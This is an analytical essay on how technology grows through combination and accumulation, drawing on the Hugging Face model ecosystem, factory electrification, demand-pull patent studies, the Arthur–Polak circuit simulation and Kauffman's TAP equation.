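Developers also share trained models on Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone can download a model and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task). Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million of the site's models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They used the models' metadata and descriptions to build family trees linking each fine-tuned model to its parent, and compared traits such as licences and languages across each family. The families varied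 widely in size and shape. Related models were more alike than unrelated ones, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Descendants were therefore changing quickly and in the same directions, for instance from supporting several languages towards supporting only English.

This is good evidence for the accumulation claim, since published models become starting points for later ones. It supports the origin claim much less, because a fine-tuned model usually has one parent and differs from it by further training, which is closer to Darwin's descent with modification than to Arthur's combination. Merged models are the exception, since developers make them from two or more existing models. The number of models on a site also shows only how many were uploaded, and some may have had no users.

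The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is closer to IBM's standard interface. It is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A tool's developer writes a small program, called a server, that gives the application a list of available actions, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model chooses an action and supplies the inputs, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could take 500 connectors without a standard, but with a shared standard each application and each tool needs one implementation, for a total of 60.

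Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. Like the number of models on Hugging Face, this count measures the supply of parts better than their use. The interface is also less strictly specified than a plug, because the model has to interpret descriptions written in ordinary language. Two models can connect correctly to the same server, yet one may choose the right action while the other does not.

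The inside of a trained network is much less modular than this surrounding software. Training adjusts the weights together, so what one unit does depends on what the others do, and no design rule fixes the boundary between them. Developers can't normally cut the part that handles French out of one language model and install it in another. Even when two networks have the same layout, if they were trained separately from different random starting weights, averaging their weights usually produces a network that doesn't work, because nothing makes the seventh unit in one do the same job as the seventh unit in the other.

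Components are easier to recombine when they share ancestry. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, in *Model Soups* (2022), fine-tuned many copies of the same pre-trained model with different settings and averaged their weights. The averaged model often performed better than the best single copy and took no more compute to run than one copy. The copies had started from the same weights, so their units still corresponded closely enough to combine. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train to specialise a model, also depend on shared ancestry. An adapter for one base model will generally not work on an unrelated one, even if both models use the same framework and connect to the same tools.

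## How do new families of technology reorganise an economy, and do they create their own demand?

Components tend to come in families whose members fit together and call for the same skills. For example, an adapter may work only with its own base model. Arthur calls a family of technologies a domain when they share components, working practices and a set of phenomena. Electronics is a domain, and so are canals, which an essay on HackerNoon says rely on heavy things floating and moving easily on water. Engineers usually choose a domain before they design anything, often without thinking about it, and then look for parts within it.

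Redomaining means carrying out an old purpose with components from a different domain. In *The Evolution of Technology*, an interview in the magazine strategy+business, Arthur gives the example of film studios, which at first used computers only for jobs such as bookkeeping. In the 1980s they began to remake their existing graphic effects digitally. Aircraft makers similarly replaced the cables and rods running from the pilot's controls with electrical signals from a computer. Both changes kept the old purpose but gave designers parts that the old domain did not have. Once an effect exists as data, for example, a studio can copy it, edit it and combine it with anything else a computer can process.

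### From drive shafts to electric motors

Factory power is a well-documented case. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American manufacturers moved from steam to electricity between 1880 and 1930. Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories had one central steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts and pulleys carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop work.

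Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years afterwards, owners who bought a motor usually put it where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts in place. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the machinery on the factory floor worked just as it had before.

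Engineers then tried group drive, in which each set of related machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Wires replaced the shafts altogether only with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe benefits of unit drive that an owner would have missed by seeing the motor only as a cheaper steam engine. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up with a shaft. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls didn't have to support heavy shafting. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest, which is again the benefit of modularity.

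### How a domain grows and ages

A domain builds up over decades around a phenomenon or a few key technologies; nobody invents one as Whittle invented a jet engine. *More on nature of technology* (2010), a blog commentary on Arthur's chapter about domains, gives surgery as an example. People have long performed amputations and caesarean sections, but operations were rare while they were agonising and often fatal. Surgery could grow only after anaesthetics, antiseptics and a better knowledge of anatomy arrived. Surgeons then learned from each other's operations, and new instruments and procedures followed. Other domains have also had to wait, as electronics did for electrification.

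The knowledge in a domain can outlast the products that people first used it for. Arthur's example is Akron, Ohio, once the headquarters of the American tyre companies. The companies left in the 1980s, but people there still knew a great deal about polymer chemistry and used that knowledge to make new products. As domains age, some die out, as the horse-drawn buggy did, while others, such as piped water, become so ordinary that people stop thinking of them as technology.

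In a mature domain, engineers spend much of their effort adding parts to existing designs to push them past their limits. Arthur's book calls this structural deepening. In factories powered by line shafts, for example, builders ran belts through holes in the ceilings to carry power between floors. Fire could spread through the holes, so builders enclosed the belts in expensive towers. The shafts also needed constant oil, and a large plant might have thousands of drip oilers, which the machine operators usually had to fill and adjust every day.

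Arthur argues that an elaborate old design tends to survive for some time after a better principle becomes available. The new principle starts out crude, while the old design has years of refinements and a trained workforce behind it. The new principle gets its chance only when further additions to the old design bring little improvement. This fits the line shaft fairly well, but owners of large factories also had a financial reason to keep steam. By 1891 engineers had compared the costs of turning shafts by steam and by electricity, and electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, but steam still cost less in large plants.

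### The economy as an expression of its technologies

Arthur says in the magazine interview that the economy "is its technologies", and that it emerges from them as an ecosystem emerges from its species. He thinks economists have this backwards when they picture the economy as a container for technologies, as they often do, in which a better steelmaking process replaces a worse one and little else changes. But his definition of technology also covers tax laws, traffic lights and venture capital, which makes his claim nearly true by definition.

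According to the Santa Fe Institute, Arthur holds that an economy "encounters" an important new body of technology rather than adopting it, and that industries and the technology then change as they adapt to each other. This claim could turn out to be false, but if it is true, the largest effects should come late, after much reorganisation.

Arthur's book breaks the process into steps, which the electric motor can illustrate. The new technology replaces an older one, as motors replaced steam engines in mills. It then needs supporting technologies and organisations, such as power stations, transmission lines and companies to run them. As the older technology disappears, so does the need for whatever supported it, such as the belt towers in factories that no longer use line shafts. Meanwhile, engineers can build the new technology into other things, as they built motors into trolleys and refrigerators.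 Finally, costs and prices adjust, which changes what is worth inventing next. The steps overlap in practice, and any of them can restart the sequence elsewhere.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, a podcast interview, Arthur says that a need comes first, a cluster of technologies meets it, the cluster transforms industries, and those industries transform society over decades. He sees technology as the main driver of these changes. The history of electrification offers a way to check both whether the changes take that long and whether technology drives them.

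### Why electrification took forty years

In 1990 many economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that electricity had been just as slow to have an effect. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories to 50 per cent. Their start was even slower, as Devine's figures imply that they supplied only about a quarter of one per cent in 1889, several years after the first factory motor. By 1929 they supplied about 78 per cent.

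Productivity in American manufacturing rose quickly only after a long delay. David and Wright measure it with total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. This measure grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause more than chance gains in a few industries.

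The delay occurred mainly because it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. Power was also fairly expensive until after 1914, when regional utilities with large central stations cut their rates. They could do so partly because political changes had largely freed them from regulation by town governments. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new factories around unit drive.

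This is roughly what Arthur would expect, since the big gains came only after firms had changed their buildings, layouts and source of power. But ordinary investment reasoning also explains the delay, without a theory of domains, because an owner with a sound steam plant has good reason to wait until it wears out before replacing it.

The delay also varied between countries. By 1930 factory electrification was more complete in Japan than in the United States, even though Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology. Many Japanese factories had not yet mechanised, so their owners had less old equipment to scrap. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Countries that electrified later could copy a working system and avoid the leaders' mistakes.

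Changes in the labour market also contributed to the growth. The First World War and later legislation ended mass European immigration to the United States, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers left. David and Wright regard these changes as largely independent of electricity, and they attribute the extraordinary growth of the 1920s to the combination of the two. British manufacturers electrified as well, but their productivity grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937. The different results of the same domain in two economies fit Arthur's remark that technology and industry adapt to each other better than his claim about which drives the other.

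### Where needs come from

An opportunity niche is a need that a technology could profitably meet or a problem it could profitably solve. Arthur traces these niches to three sources: human wants, the needs of technologies, and the problems that technologies cause. If many niches come from the last two sources, technology creates much of its own demand, and the number of things worth inventing should grow with the number of technologies. The simulation Arthur built with Polak doesn't include these sources, because it starts with a fixed list of needs.

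The early electricity business shows how a technology's own needs can create demand. Edison's customers used their lamps mostly at night, so the generators were mostly idle during the day. The Edison Electric Light Company encouraged factories to buy motors because it could power them in the daytime at little extra cost. By late 1886, 250 of the motors that Frank Sprague had designed for Edison's circuits were running in American cities. The belt tower is an example of the third source, since people wanted it only because the shaft system had made it easier for fires to spread.

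Both niches, however, depended on what other people wanted. A factory owner paid for a belt tower only because customers bought the factory's cloth. Economists call this derived demand. It can pass through a long chain of technologies, but it disappears if nobody buys the final product.

In a passage of his book reproduced on Goodreads, Arthur goes further and says that without unmet needs "nothing novel would appear in technology". The laser is a difficult case for this claim, since Arthur says on the podcast that people saw little use for it when it appeared, around 1960. Most of its niches came later, in printers, computers and much else. Physicists' wish for a new kind of light source could count as a need, but by that standard every invention meets a need, because somebody wanted to make it, and the claim no longer rules anything out.

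### Does demand lead invention?

The best-known evidence that demand leads invention comes from Jacob Schmookler, the economist who had criticised Ogburn's exponential curve. He thought the ability to invent was widespread and flexible, so inventors would go where the market was largest. To test this, he compared the number of American patents on capital goods, the equipment firms use to make other things, with investment by the industries that used the equipment. Across up to 23 industries, investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents.

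He got a much weaker result, about 43 per cent, when he sorted patents by the industry that produced the invention and compared them with that industry's sales. He argued that knowledge determines which industries invent, while demand determines which customers they invent for. A chemical firm can invent for textile mills or for farms, and will choose whichever pays better.

Schmookler's sample was small and included many older industries, such as timber and clothing. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries. Four students, most of them trained in chemistry or engineering, examined about 15,000 patents that 443 large corporations had received in 1976 and 1977. They recorded where each invention came from and who was likely to use it. In this larger sample, investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in equipment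 patents, but measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in patents on new industrial materials. Doubling an industry's investment went with about 60 per cent more equipment inventions, whereas Schmookler had found that inventions roughly doubled as well.

Scherer then sorted the industries that produced the inventions into seven groups according to how rich their scientific and technical knowledge seemed. Sales alone accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in the industries' patent counts. Once he allowed for the groups, the figure rose to 81 per cent. An extra million dollars of sales went with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in mainly mechanical industries. He reasonably concluded that both demand and technological opportunity matter.

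His results give some support to Arthur's second source of niches, because firms that run machines do seem to prompt inventors to develop better ones. But the results don't show whether investment or invention comes first. Patents were most closely related to investment made at about the time of the inventions, with no sign of the lag one would expect if inventors were responding to earlier investment. Scherer thought this might be chance, or that inventors might anticipate demand. It is also possible that firms invested because better equipment had become available.

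Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticise another set of studies, which attributed individual innovations to market demand. They argue that these studies confuse demand with need. Demand is what buyers will purchase at a given price, whereas human needs are almost unlimited. Managers asked about a successful product will nearly always name a need it met, but that does little to explain why the product appeared when it did. For example, people had wanted a cure for infected wounds for thousands of years before penicillin, so the need can't explain why they got one in the 1940s. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, found that the research overall had not settled whether the market or technology leads innovation.

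In 1969, Nathan Rosenberg had already suggested a more specific way in which technology directs its own development. When engineers improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck, and inventors turn to it. In the eighteenth century, John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep weavers supplied with yarn. The spinning machines that followed produced so much yarn that weaving became the bottleneck again, which encouraged work on power looms. In both cases an earlier invention created the need, and the need was definite enough to guide inventors. Even so, inventors may know where the bottleneck is and not have the means to fix it. The spinning jenny came about thirty years after Kay's shuttle.

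### Needs that nobody will pay for

New technologies may cause many problems without creating demand for solutions, because a need is not yet a niche if nobody is able and willing to pay. Jim Rutt, who hosts the podcast on which Arthur appeared, recalls that his team was trying to build a system that used a satellite data network and had to reject several solutions that would have worked because they cost more than about $200 a month per customer. For much the same reason, drug companies have long neglected diseases that mainly affect poor people.

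One reply is that the definition already covers this, since a niche is a need that a technology could profitably meet. The payer doesn't have to be the person with the need. Governments, for example, paid for radar because they feared bombers. This reply preserves the concept but weakens the claim that technology creates its own demand, because part of that demand depends on incomes and politics.

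Small weaving workshops in Japan could not afford to run power looms with a steam engine, because an engine was expensive to install however little they used it. Small electric motors made power looms affordable, and the workshops replaced their hand looms. According to David and Wright, electrification was about as profitable for small factories as for large ones. The workshops had presumably always wanted faster looms, and they bought them when an earlier technology, the electric motor, lowered the cost of powering them.

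### Chips, electricity and customers for AI

The growth of AI data centres is a recent test of both ideas. Training and running large models takes huge numbers of parallel processors, mostly descended from graphics chips, along with fast memory and a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers so that it could supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres.

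This is Arthur's second source of niches on a very large scale. The requirements of one technology became markets for several others, and the new buyers outbid some of the old ones. But the demand is still derived. Technology companies and their investors were paying for many of these data centres because they expected future customers, so their orders for chips reflected how useful they thought AI would be.

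The customers were moving more slowly. In a regular survey by the US Census Bureau, the share of American firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in early August 2025. (The Bureau has since widened the question to cover any business function, so its later, higher figures are not comparable.) In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The Census figure is lower because the Bureau samples firms of every size, most of them small, and was asking a narrower question. Even among McKinsey's respondents, only about a third said their organisation had begun to scale up its use of AI, and 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit.

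These firms may resemble the mills that replaced a steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts. McKinsey's survey offers some support for this, since the companies that reported the largest benefits were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned how they work. But these are managers' reports about their own companies, and well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at making money. A slow start also doesn't prove that a surge will follow, because a technology that most firms had little use for would spread slowly too. The evidence would be more convincing if, among similar firms using the same AI tools, those that reorganised did clearly better than those that did not. David and Wright have similar evidence for electricity. In the 1920s, the American industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from each dollar of capital.

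## Can blind combination build complex technology?

Researchers can rerun a simulation with something changed, whereas historians can't rerun electrification without the electric motor to see what factories would have done instead. Arthur and Polak used a simulation, published in 2006, to test whether random combination could start with one elementary part and produce a machine that adds numbers, with no engineer guiding it.

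They used logic circuits because a computer can calculate exactly what any combination of circuits does. In a passage of his 2009 book that the Santa Fe Institute reproduces, Arthur notes that a computer would struggle to judge whether some combination of papermaking and the Haber process made sense.

### How the program invents

A logic circuit takes in 0s and 1s and puts out 0s and 1s. Its truth table lists the output for every possible input. The program usually starts with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic function, as *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) points out.

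Three NAND gates make an OR circuit, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. The first input goes to both input pins of one gate, which outputs the opposite of that input. The second input goes to both input pins of a second gate, which inverts it in the same way. The third gate takes these two results and outputs 0 only when both are 1, which happens only when both original inputs were 0.

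At each step the program picks 2 to 12 components and wires them together at random, without loops. About half its picks are the NAND gate or circuits that already meet a need exactly, and nearly all the others come from the rest of its library. It then compares the new circuit's truth table with a list of needs, which range from negation to adding two 8-bit numbers. The list has 87 entries if each circuit size is counted separately.

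The program keeps a new circuit if it comes closer to meeting some need than any earlier circuit, or if it does the same job as an earlier one at lower cost, which depends on the number of components. Later steps can then use the new circuit as a single component. The new circuit also replaces the one it improves on, including inside every other circuit that used it.

The program therefore gives credit to circuits that are nearly correct. One circuit, labelled TECH-712, added two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit of the sum wrong. That digit should be 1 when exactly one of the two lowest input digits is 1, a function called exclusive-or. The program later wired TECH-712 to a circuit that computes exclusive-or, producing a correct 2-bit adder.

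### What it built, and why luck alone could not

Within 250,000 steps, which took about 20 hours of computer time, the most complex circuits to appear included a 4-bit adder, a circuit that checks whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and AND and OR circuits with eight inputs. No single run produced all of them.

Arthur and Polak then shortened the list to needs they considered useful for building adders. With this shorter list, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps, whereas some runs with the general list took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. A long, varied list produced a broad library but slow progress towards any particular complex circuit. Arthur's book reports the 8-bit adder alongside the results of the 250,000-step runs without mentioning the shorter list, which makes the process look less guided than it was.

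Even so, an 8-bit adder is far beyond what random wiring could find in one go. It has 16 inputs, eight for each number, and 9 outputs, because the sum may need an extra digit. Sixteen inputs can take 2^16, or 65,536, different combinations of values. For each of these, a circuit with 9 outputs can give any of 2^9, or 512, answers. The number of possible functions is therefore:

(2^9)^(2^16) = 2^589,824

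There are more than 10^177,554 such functions, and only one of them is 8-bit addition. Finding it is somewhat easier than that count implies, because random wiring doesn't produce every function equally often, and addition needs a much smaller circuit than most functions of that size. But there are still far more than 250,000 ways to wire together a few dozen gates.

The program gets around this by saving its partial successes. Suppose a device needs four new parts, and random search finds each of them about once in a thousand tries. Finding all four in the same try would take about a trillion tries (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). If the searcher can recognise each part and keep it, finding all four takes about 4,000 tries. Simon's watchmaker Hora benefits similarly from keeping his finished sub-assemblies. Potter (2026), in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, also treats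 the simulation as a way to simplify a search problem.

### Stepping stones

The searcher has to recognise a useful part before the finished device exists, and in the simulation the list of needs makes this possible. Arthur and Polak tested how much this mattered by removing the full adder from their list of needs for adders. A full adder adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. Without that entry, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

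A 2-bit adder has only four inputs and three outputs, but that allows 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible functions. The program could still earn credit for circuits that came close to a 2-bit adder, but this was evidently not enough. When the full adder was on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, because circuits on the way to the full adder were useful for both.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues had found something similar in a simulation of biological evolution (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, 2003). Their digital organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processing time. An organism that performed a logic function earned extra processing time and so reproduced faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of digits and shows where they match. It requires at least five NAND operations,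 and the ancestral organism could not perform any logic functions.

When the experimenters rewarded all eight simpler functions as well as EQU, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still did. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tried about three-quarters more genetic variants on average. So evolving EQU required some stepping stones, but no particular one. The full adder seems to have been harder to do without, perhaps because the list for adders offered few other routes.

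Some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, a copying error destroyed an organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful one.

This comparison supports the importance of stepping stones but weakens the simulation as evidence for Arthur's origin claim. The digital organisms reproduced asexually, so each differed from its one parent only by copying errors, yet they still built a complex function out of simpler ones. Saving useful intermediate results therefore helps ordinary descent with modification as well as combination. Arthur and Polak's program could only combine, so we can't infer from its success how often real inventions begin by combination.

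### What happened when others reran it

In a master's thesis at MIT, *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation*, Harsh (2011) reran Arthur and Polak's code with a list of 16 needs leading up to the 8-bit adder, and the program again built complex circuits. Harsh also describes a default setting that guides the random search by limiting the program to the next three unsolved needs, ordered from simple to complex. When he removed this limit, the program started on the harder circuits much earlier but never finished many of them.

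Other changes to the program confirmed that it depends on its library. When Harsh made it discard unused parts frequently, it did much worse. When he let it reuse only finished solutions, not half-finished ones, it couldn't meet even some fairly simple needs. Allowing 24 components per step instead of 12 gave the best results, but allowing 100 made them worse. He shows only one run for each change, and runs vary by chance, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. Still, the results are good evidence for the accumulation claim within this small simulation, because removing stored parts slowed or stopped later invention.

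Harsh also tried genetic programming, a method that improves designs by splicing together pieces of existing ones. It failed to produce even the full adder. He thinks this was mainly because a solved circuit existed in only one of a thousand candidate designs, and random splicing was very unlikely to copy it whole. This suggests that combining parts works only if something also keeps the good ones intact. But his population was tiny by the field's standards, and he represented circuits in a restrictive way, so a better version of genetic programming might have succeeded.

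He had hoped to see progress speed up, as the acceleration claim predicts, but it slowed over each run. This is a weak test of real technology, since the needs became harder, the list was finite and he measured the circuits' correctness, not their value. But it shows that a growing library doesn't guarantee acceleration when the capacity to search it stays fixed.

More searchers help, though less than one might expect. In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) modified the simulation so that groups of one, two, four or eight agents built circuits separately and pooled them after each trial. They ran each group size 20 times, with up to 100,000 trials per run to meet 16 needs. A single agent never met them all. Pairs met them all in 2 runs, and groups of four in 11 of the 19 runs that did not crash. Groups of eight succeeded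 in all 20 runs, after about 53,000 trials on average.

Yet eight agents did not produce new kinds of circuit eight times as fast as one. Suyama and Sato suggest that this is because no agent can use a component until one of them has built it, however many agents there are. New circuits also came in repeated S-shaped curves, with a burst after each key component and a plateau once the agents had exhausted its uses. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they regard it as open to debate. Unlike real engineers, their agents did not collaborate while building.

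### Key parts and avalanches

Arthur and Polak had seen the same bursts. In one kind of run, little happened until a full adder appeared after about 32,000 steps, and then adders for 2-, 3- and 4-bit numbers followed fairly quickly. A few components were used very often, while most were used rarely. The distribution roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of uses divides the number of components used that often by a constant factor.

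The order of invention affected which components the program used most. Implication is a function that outputs 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. In some runs, the program happened to find implication before negation, which is simpler, and built implication into dozens of other circuits. Its use declined later, as negation and other simpler parts became available. Arthur compares this to bronze and iron, since people will make many of the same tools from whichever metal they discover first.

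New circuits also made old ones obsolete. Suppose circuit A is used only as a part of circuit B. If the program finds a better way to do B's job without A, then A is no longer needed and drops out, and parts used only in A may drop out too. Arthur and Polak call these cascades avalanches, after the slides on a pile of sand, and compare them to Schumpeter's "gales of destruction". Most avalanches were small, and their sizes again roughly followed a power law.

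One would expect a power law of this kind from self-organised criticality, a state that some systems reach without outside tuning, in which a small disturbance may do nothing or may set off a cascade of almost any size. Arthur and Polak call their data only "suggestive" of such a state when they present them, because the network never contained many technologies and so the range of avalanche sizes was short. In their conclusion, however, they write of "a strong indication". The more cautious wording seems right, since other distributions can look much like a power law over a short range.

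The avalanches are also simpler than real obsolescence. When a better circuit appears, the program replaces the old one everywhere at once, with no expense for switching, whereas American factories kept their line shafts for decades after electric motors became available.

### How much the experimenters supplied

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Arthur can reply the same way only if real needs also rise in small steps, each worth meeting for its own sake. He thinks they sometimes do, and suggests that radar might not have developed without an earlier need for radio communication. Other goals have few useful halfway points. A fusion reactor that produces less power than it consumes leaves no electricity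 to sell, so governments and investors have had to pay for the intermediate steps in the hope of a later result.

The needs in the simulation were also unusually regular. A 4-bit adder is mostly the same small adding circuit repeated, with each copy passing its carried digit to the next, so a program that has built one copy can reuse it to build the rest. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as the complex needs, the program often couldn't reach them. It also did worse when they kept the original complex needs but replaced the intermediate ones with random tables of the same size. Saved parts are useful only if they can be reused in later problems. Many real technologies do repeat their parts, such as the rows of blades in a jet engine's compressor, but nobody has measured whether human needs in general are as regular as those in the simulation.

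Logic circuits are also exceptionally easy to combine and test. Any output can feed any input, and the program can immediately compute exactly what the new circuit does. Whittle, by contrast, had trouble getting even a known kind of component, the combustion chamber, to work in his engine. But he knew a lot about engines and didn't choose his parts at random. Korhonen and Kasmire (2012) propose a different model in *Adder*. They list the difficulty of including rational search among the drawbacks of existing simulations, along with static environments. Arthur and Polak acknowledge that engineers rarely combine components blindly, and compare their method to combinatorial chemistry, in which researchers make large numbers of compounds and test which ones are useful.

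## How fast would technology grow if every combination could be tried?

Arthur and Polak's program tested one random combination at each step, so its progress depended on how many combinations it could test. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors have studied the opposite extreme, in which every possible combination can be tried at every step. Their model is the clearest mathematical version of the acceleration claim. It predicts much faster growth than technology has ever shown, which raises the question of why actual growth has been slower.

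### The adjacent possible

The adjacent possible is everything that could arise in one step from what exists now. Kauffman first used the term for chemistry. In a 1996 passage quoted in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023), he applied it to kinds of molecule that don't exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual". Once one of them forms, it can react too, bringing further molecules within reach. Technology is similarly limited by what already exists. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) point out in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* that people could not share video over the internet when connections carried only 14.4 kilobits a second.

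What counts as one step is a matter of judgement. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) places the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was trying to build rockets. This is a very loose use of the term, since the Shuttle also needed digital computers, which nobody had yet built.

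Kauffman holds that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. Taalbi (2022) notes in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* that measuring its size afterwards is just as hard, unless people went on to discover everything in it. Kauffman and his co-authors avoid this problem by counting combinations of existing things.

### The TAP equation

The equation of the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, or TAP equation, does the counting. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it in this form:

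M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of different items at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that become obsolete and disappear at each step. The letter i is the number of items in a combination, and C(M(t), i) is the number of different sets of i items that one can choose from the M(t) available. The success rate αᵢ is the fraction of those sets that yield a new item. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every size of combination, from pairs up to all M(t) items.

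Suppose that every combination works, nothing disappears and the stock starts with two items. They make one pair, so the next step has three items. Three items make three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven items have 120 combinations, which brings the total to 127, and the step after that brings it to about 10^38. M items have 2^M − M − 1 combinations, because each item can be in or out of a set, and the empty set and the M single items don't count as combinations.

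Some of this growth is double counting, since the equation lets the same pair produce a new item at every step. But when Cortês and colleagues removed the repeats, the number of items still grew from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17.

A lower success rate delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If only one combination in a hundred works, whatever its size, the stock takes 85 steps to pass ten billion items, the level at which Cortês and colleagues say the model has blown up. M is now an average, so it need not be a whole number. If one in ten thousand works, it takes 7,800 steps. Making larger combinations less likely to work doesn't do much to prevent the explosion either. If one pair in a hundred works and each additional item divides the success rate by another hundred, the stock passes ten billion after 144 steps.

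Pairs alone are enough to make the number of items infinite in a finite time. Steel and colleagues proved this for a version of the model in which new items appear at random times. Suppose each pair produces a new item once per year on average. Two items make one pair, so the average wait for a third item is a year. Three items make three pairs, so the next wait averages a third of a year, and the waits after that average a sixth, a tenth and so on. Although there are infinitely many waits, their averages add up to only two years. Mathematicians call the point at which a quantity becomes infinite a singularity.

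If each new item instead came from modifying one existing item at a fixed rate, the waits would be a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The sum of these waits has no upper limit, so growth would be exponential, with no singularity. Combination can make growth faster than exponential, which is the mathematical core of the acceleration claim.

The infinity is partly an artefact, because it appears only if time is continuous, as Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) point out in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. A model with separate time steps gives a finite number at every step. But one of those numbers is 10^38, so the finite version is no more believable as a forecast.

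### Loss, and why there is no warning

If items disappear fast enough, they can stop the explosion. Take two items and a success rate of 0.01. There is one pair, so the stock gains 0.01 items per step on average. It loses 2 × μ. Gains and losses balance when μ is 0.005, and the general formula for this critical loss rate is:

μ = α × (2^M − M − 1) / M

The stock shrinks to nothing if the loss rate is above the critical value and grows explosively if it is below. The balance is unstable because gains rise much faster than losses as the stock grows. With three items, for example, there are four combinations, so at the same rates the stock gains 0.04 items per step and loses only 0.015. Even at a loss rate of 0.004999, just under the critical value, the explosive growth is delayed only until step 686.

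In the random version, Steel and colleagues proved that every run ends in explosion or extinction. They simulated ten runs that each started with ten items and lost on average 1 per cent of their items per step. Seven exploded and three died out. Either outcome was possible until a run reached about 100 items, after which the explosion came quickly.

Growth looks flat before the blow-up. In the run that takes 85 steps, the equation gives fewer than three items after 50 steps, about five after 75, and more than ten billion after 85. Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, because every existing combination can occur with or without it. The wait for the next item therefore at least halves, and the first few items take up nearly all the time.

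Growth can also look steadily exponential at first. Cortês and colleagues tried a variant in which people also modify single items, which adds 1 per cent to the stock per step, while only one combination in a million works. The stock grows exponentially until it reaches about 17 items, around step 210. Seventeen items have about 131,000 combinations, so combination now adds nearly as much per step as modification does, and it soon becomes the main source of growth. The exponential part of the curve doesn't indicate when this will happen.

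This makes the acceleration claim hard to test against history, because we would expect centuries of steady growth whether or not an explosion was coming.

### The Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion

World output per person stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year, in 1990 prices, until the Industrial Revolution. By 2008 it was over 7,600 dollars. Historians and economists have proposed many special causes for this growth, such as Calvinism or the institutions that England acquired after 1688. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue that no special cause was needed. On their account, people have been tinkering with goods and combining them in much the same way since the Stone Age, and this was bound to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a takeoff.

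Their version of the TAP equation includes the modification of single goods and stops at combinations of four. It has no separate term for loss. The number of goods then determines how productive the world economy is:

Y = M × K^β × L^(1−β)

Here Y is world output, M the number of different goods, K the capital stock, L the population and β the share of output that goes to capital. Saving adds to the capital stock and wear reduces it.

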